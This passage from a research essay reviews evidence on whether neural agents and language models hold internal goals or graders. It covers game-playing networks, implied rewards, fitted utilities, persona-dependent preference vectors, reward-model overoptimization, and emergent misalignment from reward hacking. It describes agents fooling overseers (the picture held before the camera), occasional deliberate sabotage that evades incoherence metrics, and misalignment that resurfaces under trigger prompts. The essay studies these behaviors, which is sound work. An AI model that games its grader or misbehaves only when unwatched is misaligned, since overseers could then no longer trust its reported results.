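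There is evidence that something like this happens. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, for which only a residual probability of the correct move remains, to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's expectations about which moves are usually good, override the look-ahead. A researcher who found only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move. This is a practical example of Shah's point that an agent can contain accurate predictions that don't affect what it does.

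Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, approached chess from the other direction. They started with a strong engine that searches, and trained a network to approximate its judgements without searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by an independent group, describes the result as grandmaster-level play. Ruoss and colleagues also compared three versions of the same architecture, which differed in what they learned from the engine:

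- One version scores moves. A simple rule outside the network then plays the legal move with the highest score.
- Another scores positions. The program tries each legal move, has the network score the position that results, and plays the move that leads to the best one.
- The third copies moves. It learns to predict which move the engine would play, and plays that.

The version that scores positions has a separable grader, because the rules of chess determine which position each move leads to and the network only scores that position. The version that scores moves is harder to classify. It scores every option, but those scores are its whole policy, so changing them amounts to writing a new policy. The version that copies moves isn't designed to score outcomes. The engine chose those moves by evaluating positions, but the network could have learned to copy the moves without learning the evaluations.

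Comparing how well the three versions play shows which kind of training target works best, but not how each network arrives at its output. A network that learned to copy moves might look several moves ahead internally, as Leela does, and a network that learned to score moves might only recognise familiar patterns. The training target determines what the output means, but finding out how the network computes it requires experiments like those of Jenner and colleagues.

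### The findings compared

The table lists what each study found and what it left undone. Editing an agent's representation of a location, a route or a future move often changed its behavior, but none of these studies showed that changing only a learned score gave an agent a new goal.

| Study | What it found | What it did not find or did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun and mazes | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal; an actor that ignores its critic's peak | Any stored goal, plan or search |
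| Mini and colleagues, maze | 11 channels that track the cheese; edits that partly redirect the agent; several context-dependent goals | A plan or a score for routes; all of the ways the network tracks the cheese |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Plans that form step by step; edits that make the agent take another route | More than suggestive examples of plans being evaluated |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Sokoban | Plans up to 50 steps long; circling that gives the network time to plan | Separate values for separate plans |
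| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | How the network builds, erases and chooses paths; part of a transition model; activations that resemble values | A score separate from the plan; a measure of path length in that score |
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | Look-ahead along one line of play, which affects the chosen move | Comparison between lines; the exact algorithm |
| Cruz, Leela | Look-ahead of up to seven moves; more than one line of play | A separable score that chooses between lines |
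| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, chess | Look-ahead that learned priors override | A score that would explain which of the two prevails |
| Ruoss and colleagues, chess | Strong play without search, from a network trained on a searching engine's judgements | How the network arrives at its moves |

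## What has been found inside language models

Language models are harder to study than networks that play games. They are far larger, and a chatbot's target is less visible than a square on a board, so it is less obvious when the chatbot has pursued the wrong thing. People who say that a language model has an objective may rely on a mathematical result about training, patterns in the model's choices, or measurements of its activations. These kinds of evidence support very different conclusions, and the mathematical result is the easiest to misread.

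### The reward that a trained model implies

Developers often turn a text predictor into an assistant with the help of human comparisons. People read a prompt and two answers and say which answer is better. In the original method, developers train a reward model to predict these verdicts, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi$ be the model in training, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model it started from. The training objective is

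$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

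The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, raises those of answers with high reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

People compare two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model until the first term on the right fits the human judgments. The paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model".

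Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with A 20% of the time and with B 80% of the time, and training makes the two equally likely. If $\beta$ is 1, the implied reward of A exceeds that of B by

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.5}{0.8} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

Under the standard formula for converting rewards into preferences, this corresponds to preferring A 80% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the same two models correspond to preferring A only 53% of the time. So the implied reward depends on the starting model and on $\beta$, and neither is part of the finished model.

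During training, the procedure calculates the implied reward and makes larger changes when this reward puts the two answers in the wrong order. The finished model doesn't calculate it. Doing so would require running both the model and its predecessor on the complete text and comparing the probabilities, but the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time without running its predecessor, which the developers may have deleted. Like the score $T \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which can be defined for any policy, the implied reward can't change unless the policy or the reference point does. It is more informative than that score because training has fitted it to human judgments, but it still isn't a component that the model uses.

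A model's implied reward can rank answers very accurately even when the model cannot produce the correct ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model on a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, the implied reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never wrote a correct route. This can happen because the implied reward depends on how much training has raised an answer's probability. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the route's implied reward becomes large, though the model will still almost never write it.

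Razin and colleagues also compared implied rewards with reward models that have a separate scoring layer, using the same language models and training data for both. The implied rewards did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The researchers trace the weakness to the implied reward's dependence on particular words. Raising it for one answer may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another answer with the same meaning. This makes it odd to treat the implied reward as the model's own standard of a good answer.

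### Preferences that fit a utility function

Evidence from behaviour doesn't depend on how developers trained a model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

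They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as slightly random, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, it divides the gap between their means by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should then choose $x$ with a probability equal to the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For example, if the mean of $x$ is 1 higher than the mean of $y$ and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

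The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them in 25%. Larger models assigned gambles values closer to the average value of their possible results. They also valued some situations in proportion to the chance that these would lead to a good outcome.

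Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many separate comparisons that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model may nevertheless deny such a preference if asked about it directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had changed.

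Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results show that the models' choices have a structure, but the coherence theorems allow an observer to fit a utility function even to an agent that stores none. Much simpler systems also have consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to walk to one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and sometimes to a different kind afterwards. They then put two objects in each maze, often of kinds the network had never been trained to reach. One score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted which object a network would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the networks to rank objects. They tended to go to objects that shared a shape or colour with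 their old goals, and this alone made their choices fairly consistent.

The results also depend on how the researchers combined answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, pooling its answers from both orders makes each outcome win half the time, so the model appears to be indifferent between them. This is a reasonable way to treat a bias that has nothing to do with the outcomes, but it means the fitted function describes an average over ways of asking, and the model may never give that average answer in any one conversation.

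### Whether the preferences survive a change of question

*Utility Engineering* checked whether wording affected its results. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the results held up under translation into seven languages, changes to capitalisation, phrasing and option labels, and unrelated text added before the question. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that a larger change, to the model's deployment setting, does reshape its preferences.

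Studies with other tests have found less stability. Most evaluations use only one phrasing of each question. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) samples several and finds important inconsistencies in models' moral preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether surveys that compare models' values with those of human cultures produce results that describe the model or are a by-product of the survey's design, and found serious limitations in the method. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that models' apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers ask, and that the values models state differ substantially from those their choices reveal.

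Claims about exchange rates require a model's answers to be consistent about how much better one outcome is than another, as well as about which is better. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model judges that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, it should also judge that they would pay $6 to exchange the pen for the mug. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging what another person wants, so the result doesn't contradict the findings about their own choices, but it is a reason for caution about figures such as ten lives for one.

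An objective should also affect what an agent does when nobody is asking it to compare outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than a choice between A and B, but the models were still being asked about their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work when offered outcomes they apparently valued. They conclude that coherent preferences in choice tests should not count as evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour in other contexts.

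A model might fail to respond to such an offer because it doesn't expect anyone to honor it, so the experiment can't prove that the model has no stake in the outcome. But the experiment undermines the inference that a model that ranks outcomes consistently is trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. A model could learn from human writing which outcomes people usually call better and answer accordingly, without using the ranking for anything else.

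### Whether failures look like pursuit of a wrong goal

If a model had a stable but mistaken objective, its failures should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from that average:

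$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about risky AI behaviour. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. The extra time that harder tasks take doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers were more incoherent even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

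Size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that repeatedly moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. They learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps, even though all their training data came from the optimizer.

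Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would weaken the first position's prediction that capable agents converge on a single criterion. But the measure has a weakness that is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $1-p$ and always makes the same mistake the rest of the time. If each answer counts as a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, the squared error gives

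$$\text{error} = 2p, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = 2p^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2p(1-p)$$

The incoherence is therefore $1-p$. A model that behaves well 90% of the time and deliberately sabotages the task in the same way the other 10% has an incoherence of 0.9, close to the maximum. If it sabotages the task only 1% of the time, its incoherence rises to 0.99. The same problem affects an agent that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching, if its guess about this varies between attempts. This arithmetic can't explain all of the results, since larger models became both more accurate and more coherent on easy questions. But high incoherence doesn't rule out a stable policy of occasionally misbehaving.

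The score is also a proportion, whereas the danger depends on how much harm the consistent errors do. The choice of tasks is another limit, because each had a known target and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously mistaken training objective. They split bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They expect the second part to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly, because the variance and the first part both shrink. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore provides little reassurance about reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend.

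The increase in variance with longer reasoning also need not be permanent. Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to their number, as theory predicts, and a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most models. An agent that checks its own work might reduce its variance in a similar way, although it often can't undo an action in the world and try again. The models in the study date from 2025, so its results don't show how later agents with better methods of correction will fail.

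### Neurons that predict success

A model's activations can show whether it computes anything like a score, even when its behaviour doesn't. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for one such score, the expected chance of success. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe kept its accuracy when they removed all but fewer than 1% of the layer's activations from its input. The researchers call the remaining ones value neurons.

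The value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate before the model started to answer. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the neurons ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time, and was more accurate than the neurons for one of the models.

Disabling the neurons had a much larger effect. The researchers set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time, in four layers of a 7-billion-weight model. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one layer, the change also greatly reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests but barely affected the recall of facts.

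This suggests that the model needs these neurons to reason well, but showing that damage makes a model worse isn't enough to pass the strict test for a grader. The authors call their evidence preliminary. A differently trained probe might have selected other neurons, and some of the selected ones may just have unusually large activations. Even if the neurons do represent the chance of success, a model could predict its own performance without using that prediction to decide anything.

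Xu and colleagues also found activations that track changes in the chance of success. If the chance rises from 30% to 80% after a paragraph of reasoning, these "dopamine neurons" should indicate a gain of 0.5. The researchers built a program that has the model write four possible next paragraphs, scores each with a probe on these neurons, and keeps the best. Across three models, this solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% when the program chose a paragraph at random. The probe is a grader here, because the program uses its scores to choose between paragraphs. But the researchers supplied the search, much as AlphaZero's programmers did, and the result doesn't show that the model compares paragraphs this way without the program.

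### A direction that changes what a model chooses

Researchers can edit a language model's activations, as they did with the maze and Sokoban networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an edit to a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activations that marked a piece as "yours" to mark it as "mine", the network's predictions about the next move changed to match.

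Researchers who can read information from a model may not be able to use it to control the model. They usually look for a direction, meaning a pattern of activations that they can measure or add. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the direction that best detects a concept isn't the one that best steers the model towards it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, one direction raised the main behavioural measure from 0.132 to 0.530, but the direction that best separated the two sides of the conflict raised it only to 0.156. In one unsuccessful setting the measure seemed to double, but 98.3% of the outputs were the same repeated text.

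*Utility Engineering* reports that probes can predict fitted utilities from a model's activations, and that they work better in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a model uses this kind of information when it chooses. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict it. On new tasks, the correlation between prediction and utility was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and it stayed above 0.8 on topics missing from the probe's training.

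Gilg and colleagues call the weights of this probe a preference vector. When they added the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. A random vector of the same size had no effect, and the method worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. The researchers chose the range of strengths they reported after seeing the results. The vector steered best at an earlier layer than the one where the probe predicted best.

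Of the evidence here, the Gemma experiment comes closest to showing an internal grader. Gemma has an internal representation of how favourable an option is, and changing this representation changes its choice. But the experiment changes the evaluation of a particular task, not the standard Gemma uses to evaluate tasks. The strict test requires researchers to change that standard, so that the model then chooses a different kind of task without further intervention. The experiment also gave Gemma its options, so it doesn't show whether the model scores plans that it has to think of itself.

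The result may not hold for other models either. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted its preferences better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may be harder to steer with a single vector because it sends each token through only some parts of the network. They also found several other, unrelated directions that predict preferences.

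### Goals that belong to a character

The preferences a model displays may belong to a character that it plays. On this view, a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes one character, a helpful assistant, the default. When a chatbot declines a harmful request, it gives the reply that assistant would give. The same network can show the opposite preferences when asked to play a villain. A question about "the model's goal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which character is active.

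*Utility Engineering* unintentionally gives some support to this view. To compare models' political preferences with people's, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model simulate individual politicians and fitted a utility function to each one's simulated choices. The same weights therefore produced many utility functions. The function fitted to a model given no instructions may describe only its default character.

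Gilg and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when its character changes. They wrote either a harmful or a harmless reply into Gemma's side of the conversation and read the preference vector. With the default assistant, harmless replies scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones. After a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful replies scored 1.15 higher. A comparison probe trained on a separate network that only encodes text did not reverse its ranking, so the reversal in Gemma probably isn't just a response to the wording of the text.

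Among the seven characters tested, the evil one's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the vector had represented only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similar negative correlation with the evil character's preferences. Instead the correlation was +0.24, which is weak but positive. The vector also steered the choices of all six characters on which it was tried, from about 5% to about 95% on average. In open-ended conversation, it appeared to make the evil character more evil but had no such effect on the assistant.

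So the characters seem to share some mechanisms for representing an option as good, while the active character largely determines what counts as good. This fits none of the four positions neatly. Part of the evaluation can be explicit, since researchers can find and alter the network's representation of an option as good or bad. The goal behind that evaluation may still be tacit, spread over everything the network has learned about how such a character would behave. Designers would then have to keep a good character active as well as train it. A deception detector trained on the assistant's activations could also miss deception by a different character.

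The clearest evidence against this view would be a preference that stays the same whichever character the model plays. This would fit the idea, held by some people, that a single agent with its own aims underlies all the characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a preference across all their characters and found no clear sign of one. But most of these characters were created only by prompting, and the strongest results come from one model. In a comparison of Qwen's default assistant with a sadistic character created by further training, probes for one were almost uninformative about the other. Characters in larger models, or characters trained into the weights, may share less internal machinery than the Gemma results suggest.

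Training on long tasks could also produce aims that don't belong to any character. Brown and Young found that their maze networks kept some tendency to pursue features of their first goal even after further training with a different one. If something similar happens in language models, a pleasant character added late in training might leave older tendencies in place. Researchers could test this by training a model heavily to earn high scores on long tasks, then having it play people who don't care about scores. If the model still gave up what those people wanted in order to raise its score, the characters it was playing would not explain that goal.

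## Whether training needs a grader that cannot be fooled

Turner's side of the dispute accepts the use of graders in training, and Foster, who took that side, thought the best training methods would probably rely on one. He and Shah disagreed about how good that grader has to be. Designers have a strong reason to build an agent with its own values if it can acquire them from a mediocre grader, while an agent that aims at a grader's score needs an almost perfect one.

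### One requirement or two

Suppose designers want diamonds. Foster argued that if they build a grader-optimizer, the agent must aim at the grader's score, and the grader must judge plans correctly, including any plan the agent could think of to raise that score. If they build a values-executor, they only have to get it to aim at diamonds. Such an agent could still mistake cubic zirconia, an imitation, for diamond. But it would want to get better at telling them apart, so the designers could leave that work to the agent.

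Foster expected the objection that he was taking the agent's concept of diamond for granted. He answered that a grader-optimizer also needs a concept of something, namely the grader and its score. Even if "diamond" is the harder concept to teach, he thought the extra difficulty would be tiny compared with that of building a grader that nobody can exploit.

Another participant wrote the argument as a sum. Let $d_{\text{inst}}$ be the difficulty of instilling the intended aim and $d_{\text{eval}}$ the difficulty of building a reliable grader:

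$$\text{grader-optimizer: } d_{\text{inst}} + d_{\text{eval}}, \qquad \text{values-executor: } d_{\text{inst}}$$

Since neither difficulty can be negative, the values-executor can't be the harder one to build. Shah replied that the sum counts the same work twice. He argued that designers have to reward the right behaviour to instil an aim, so they must be able to evaluate what the agent does, and if they can do that, they already have a reliable grader. He therefore put $d_{\text{eval}}$ close to zero once designers have dealt with $d_{\text{inst}}$.

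Shah admitted that this argument was loose. Evaluation that is 80% of the way to perfect might be enough to instil values, while an agent that aims at the grader might need 99% or more, and Foster's case depends on that difference.

Turner's guess about where he and Shah differed also covered a second step, getting good results from the agent once it has its aim. Turner assigned the ratings for Shah.

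| Step | Turner, grader-optimizer | Turner, values-executor | Shah as Turner saw him, grader-optimizer | Shah as Turner saw him, values-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended kind of aim | Very, very hard | Moderate to hard | Hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from an agent that has it | Extremely hard | Hard | Very hard | Hard |

If Shah is right that both steps need the same ability to evaluate what the agent does, rating them separately makes little sense.

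### A picture in front of the camera

In Shah's example, an overseer trains an agent to make diamonds and watches it through a camera. The agent holds up a picture of diamonds, and the overseer, who can't tell the difference, rewards it. Training strengthens whatever led the agent to do this, so the overseer is accidentally building an agent that wants pictures of diamonds rather than diamonds. This agent needn't be a grader-optimizer. It might value the pictures themselves and go on making them after the overseer had discovered the trick and stopped rewarding them.

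An overseer could make a similar mistake without being tricked. If the agent's plans to make "pretty, transparent rocks" lead to diamonds in training, the overseer will reward them, and a more capable version of the agent might fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had argued that values can survive small changes, such as the loss of one of the many rules behind a liking for candy. Shah agreed but worried about a rule that favours the wrong thing, which the agent would pursue with all its abilities.

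How often the overseer has to be right depends on how well honest work pays. Suppose that before training the agent holds up a picture 1% of the time, tries to mine a diamond 10% of the time, and otherwise does something useless. A picture always earns a reward of 1. Mining succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. If training penalises the agent for straying from its starting point, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as it does for language models. With $\beta = 0.1$, the relative weights are

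$$\text{picture: } 0.01\,e^{10} \approx 220, \qquad \text{mining: } 0.10\,e^{5} \approx 14.8, \qquad \text{useless: } 0.89$$

The trained agent therefore holds up a picture 93% of the time. Suppose instead that the overseer detects the trick in 60% of cases and gives no reward when it does. Holding up a picture then gets an average reward of only 0.4, and the trained agent mines 91% of the time and holds up a picture 3% of the time. The overseer still misses the trick in 40% of cases, but the trick no longer gets more reward on average than mining.

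The harder the task, the more reliably the overseer must detect cheating. If mining succeeded only once in 100 attempts, the overseer would have to detect more than 99% of the pictures for mining to earn more reward on average. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't predict when the overseer will detect a picture. If the overseer detects pictures only in good light, and the agent can see how good the light is, it can learn to mine in good light and hold up pictures in the dark.

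A separate argument for values-executors is that they need a reliable grader only during training. Once an agent values diamonds, its designers can let it learn more and become smarter, and it will keep making diamonds. A grader-optimizer needs a grader that stays reliable against everything the agent ever thinks of. Shah doubted that it would be safe to let a values-executor become smarter. He thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would carelessly destroy themselves. Before changing itself, a careful values-executor would check whether the change might alter its values. But a good grader could also reject any plan that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Shah expected designers to teach either kind of caution from human examples, so he saw no advantage for values-executors.

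This reply shows that a grader-optimizer could be safe, but it would still differ from an agent that holds good values itself in when it most needs a reliable overseer. An overseer may be able to judge a weak agent's work but not the same agent's work a year later. Those later failures would matter less if the agent had acquired good values while it was weak and kept them, whereas for a grader-optimizer they would matter more as it improved. Shah had asked for a failure that affects only grader-optimizers, and this is a reasonable candidate. The argument depends on the agent acquiring the right values early, as in Turner's diamond story, and on later training not changing them.

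Shah also thought a grader should see more than a finished plan. A grader can learn little from a plan to release a certain DNA sequence into a pond, although the agent that made the plan knows what the sequence is for. He would let the grader see the reasoning behind the plan, or even the agent's whole training history. Foster went further and suggested that the central problem was understanding the reasons behind a model's decisions. Designers who understood them could choose which thoughts to reward, even when the resulting plans were too complex to judge. Shah was willing to call this accurate evaluation.

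They ended up agreeing that neither kind of agent was obviously more promising. Foster still preferred values-executors, because people would have to keep checking a grader-optimizer for tricks, and making those checks succeed would not be among its goals. Shah leaned towards grader-optimizers because designers don't fully know what they want. A grader can represent uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give a high score to a plan that helps to find out, whereas someone who trains a values-executor has to decide which stones to reward.

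### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training relies on a learned grader. Because human verdicts are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict which answers it would score higher. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of these smaller graders and tracked the large model's score during the optimization.

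They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the grader scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model's weights. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. True quality, measured from zero at the start, followed these curves:

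$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the grader and the method. This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength from the camera example. Quality rises at first, but the $\beta$ term eventually outweighs the gain. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, true quality is 0.90 with 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

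Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mainly from answers unlike those the grader learned from. For example, a grader might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of its training data, and keep rewarding length when the extra words add nothing. The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain the fall, because true quality keeps rising if the grader's errors are independent of it and both follow a bell curve.

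Larger graders and more training data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the graders hardly did better than chance. Another remedy is to train a new grader on fresh comparisons as the model changes. If $k$ graders each cover a distance of $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the total for reinforcement learning is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

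Replacing the grader therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true quality. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the steps become very small.

Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion weights exploited the grader no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable models to exploit graders faster, but the comparison covers only two sizes. They say that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

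Over-optimization can also happen without a separate grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits models trained directly on human comparisons, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

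More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons in the data, $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ the KL divergence that the designers allow. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

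$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data can contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. If $1+2pM$ is 1,000, the gain can't exceed about $3.7\sigma$, however hard the designers optimize. Doubling that limit would require increasing $1+2pM$ to a trillion. The designers should therefore let the model stray further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

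Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-weight model as the source of true preferences, graders of up to 4 billion weights, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But a bell curve assigns almost no probability to disastrously bad answers, so the good fit is weak evidence of how a grader would handle a dangerous plan.

These experiments all measure how well a grader predicts the verdicts it learned from. In Shah's example the verdict itself is wrong, because the overseer believes the picture. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study and mention a real case. A robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and more comparisons from the same viewpoint would not have corrected the error.

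### What a model learns from successful cheating

An overseer who rewards a cheat may also teach the model to misbehave in other ways. Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained to write insecure code without warning its users also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that reward hacking can have a similar effect. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning in a simple environment where it learned to cheat its grader, then tested it for misalignment elsewhere. Without precautions, cheating increased misalignment. Making the environment robust against cheating reduced the misalignment. Inoculation prompting also reduced it, by adding a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as telling the model that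 it may cheat on the task.

With inoculation prompting, the model still fools the grader by cheating and receives the reward, but it learns something less harmful, perhaps because a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions. This supports Turner's advice to ask what each reward will change inside the network. It also weakens the claim that training needs a grader nobody can fool, because designers can limit the damage from a bad grader by changing the context in which it gives rewards.

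It is less clear how well this works. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies: inoculation prompting, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and adding harmless training afterwards. All three reduced or removed misalignment on standard tests, but it came back when the researchers asked questions that resembled the training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when they also told the model to format its answers as Python strings.

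Later training on good behaviour left a similar gap. A model that had learned to write insecure code looked aligned on standard questions after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, but it still gave misaligned answers to prompts with features of code. After inoculation prompting, the statement used in training could trigger misalignment, as could harmless statements of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning.

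Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production Claude models. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who also found a model that was misaligned only in some contexts after further training on human feedback. Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments were small and used supervised examples instead of cheats a model had discovered through reinforcement learning. When they made the training more like production training, by having the model learn from its own answers or by including reasoning in the examples, misalignment became less frequent but didn't disappear.

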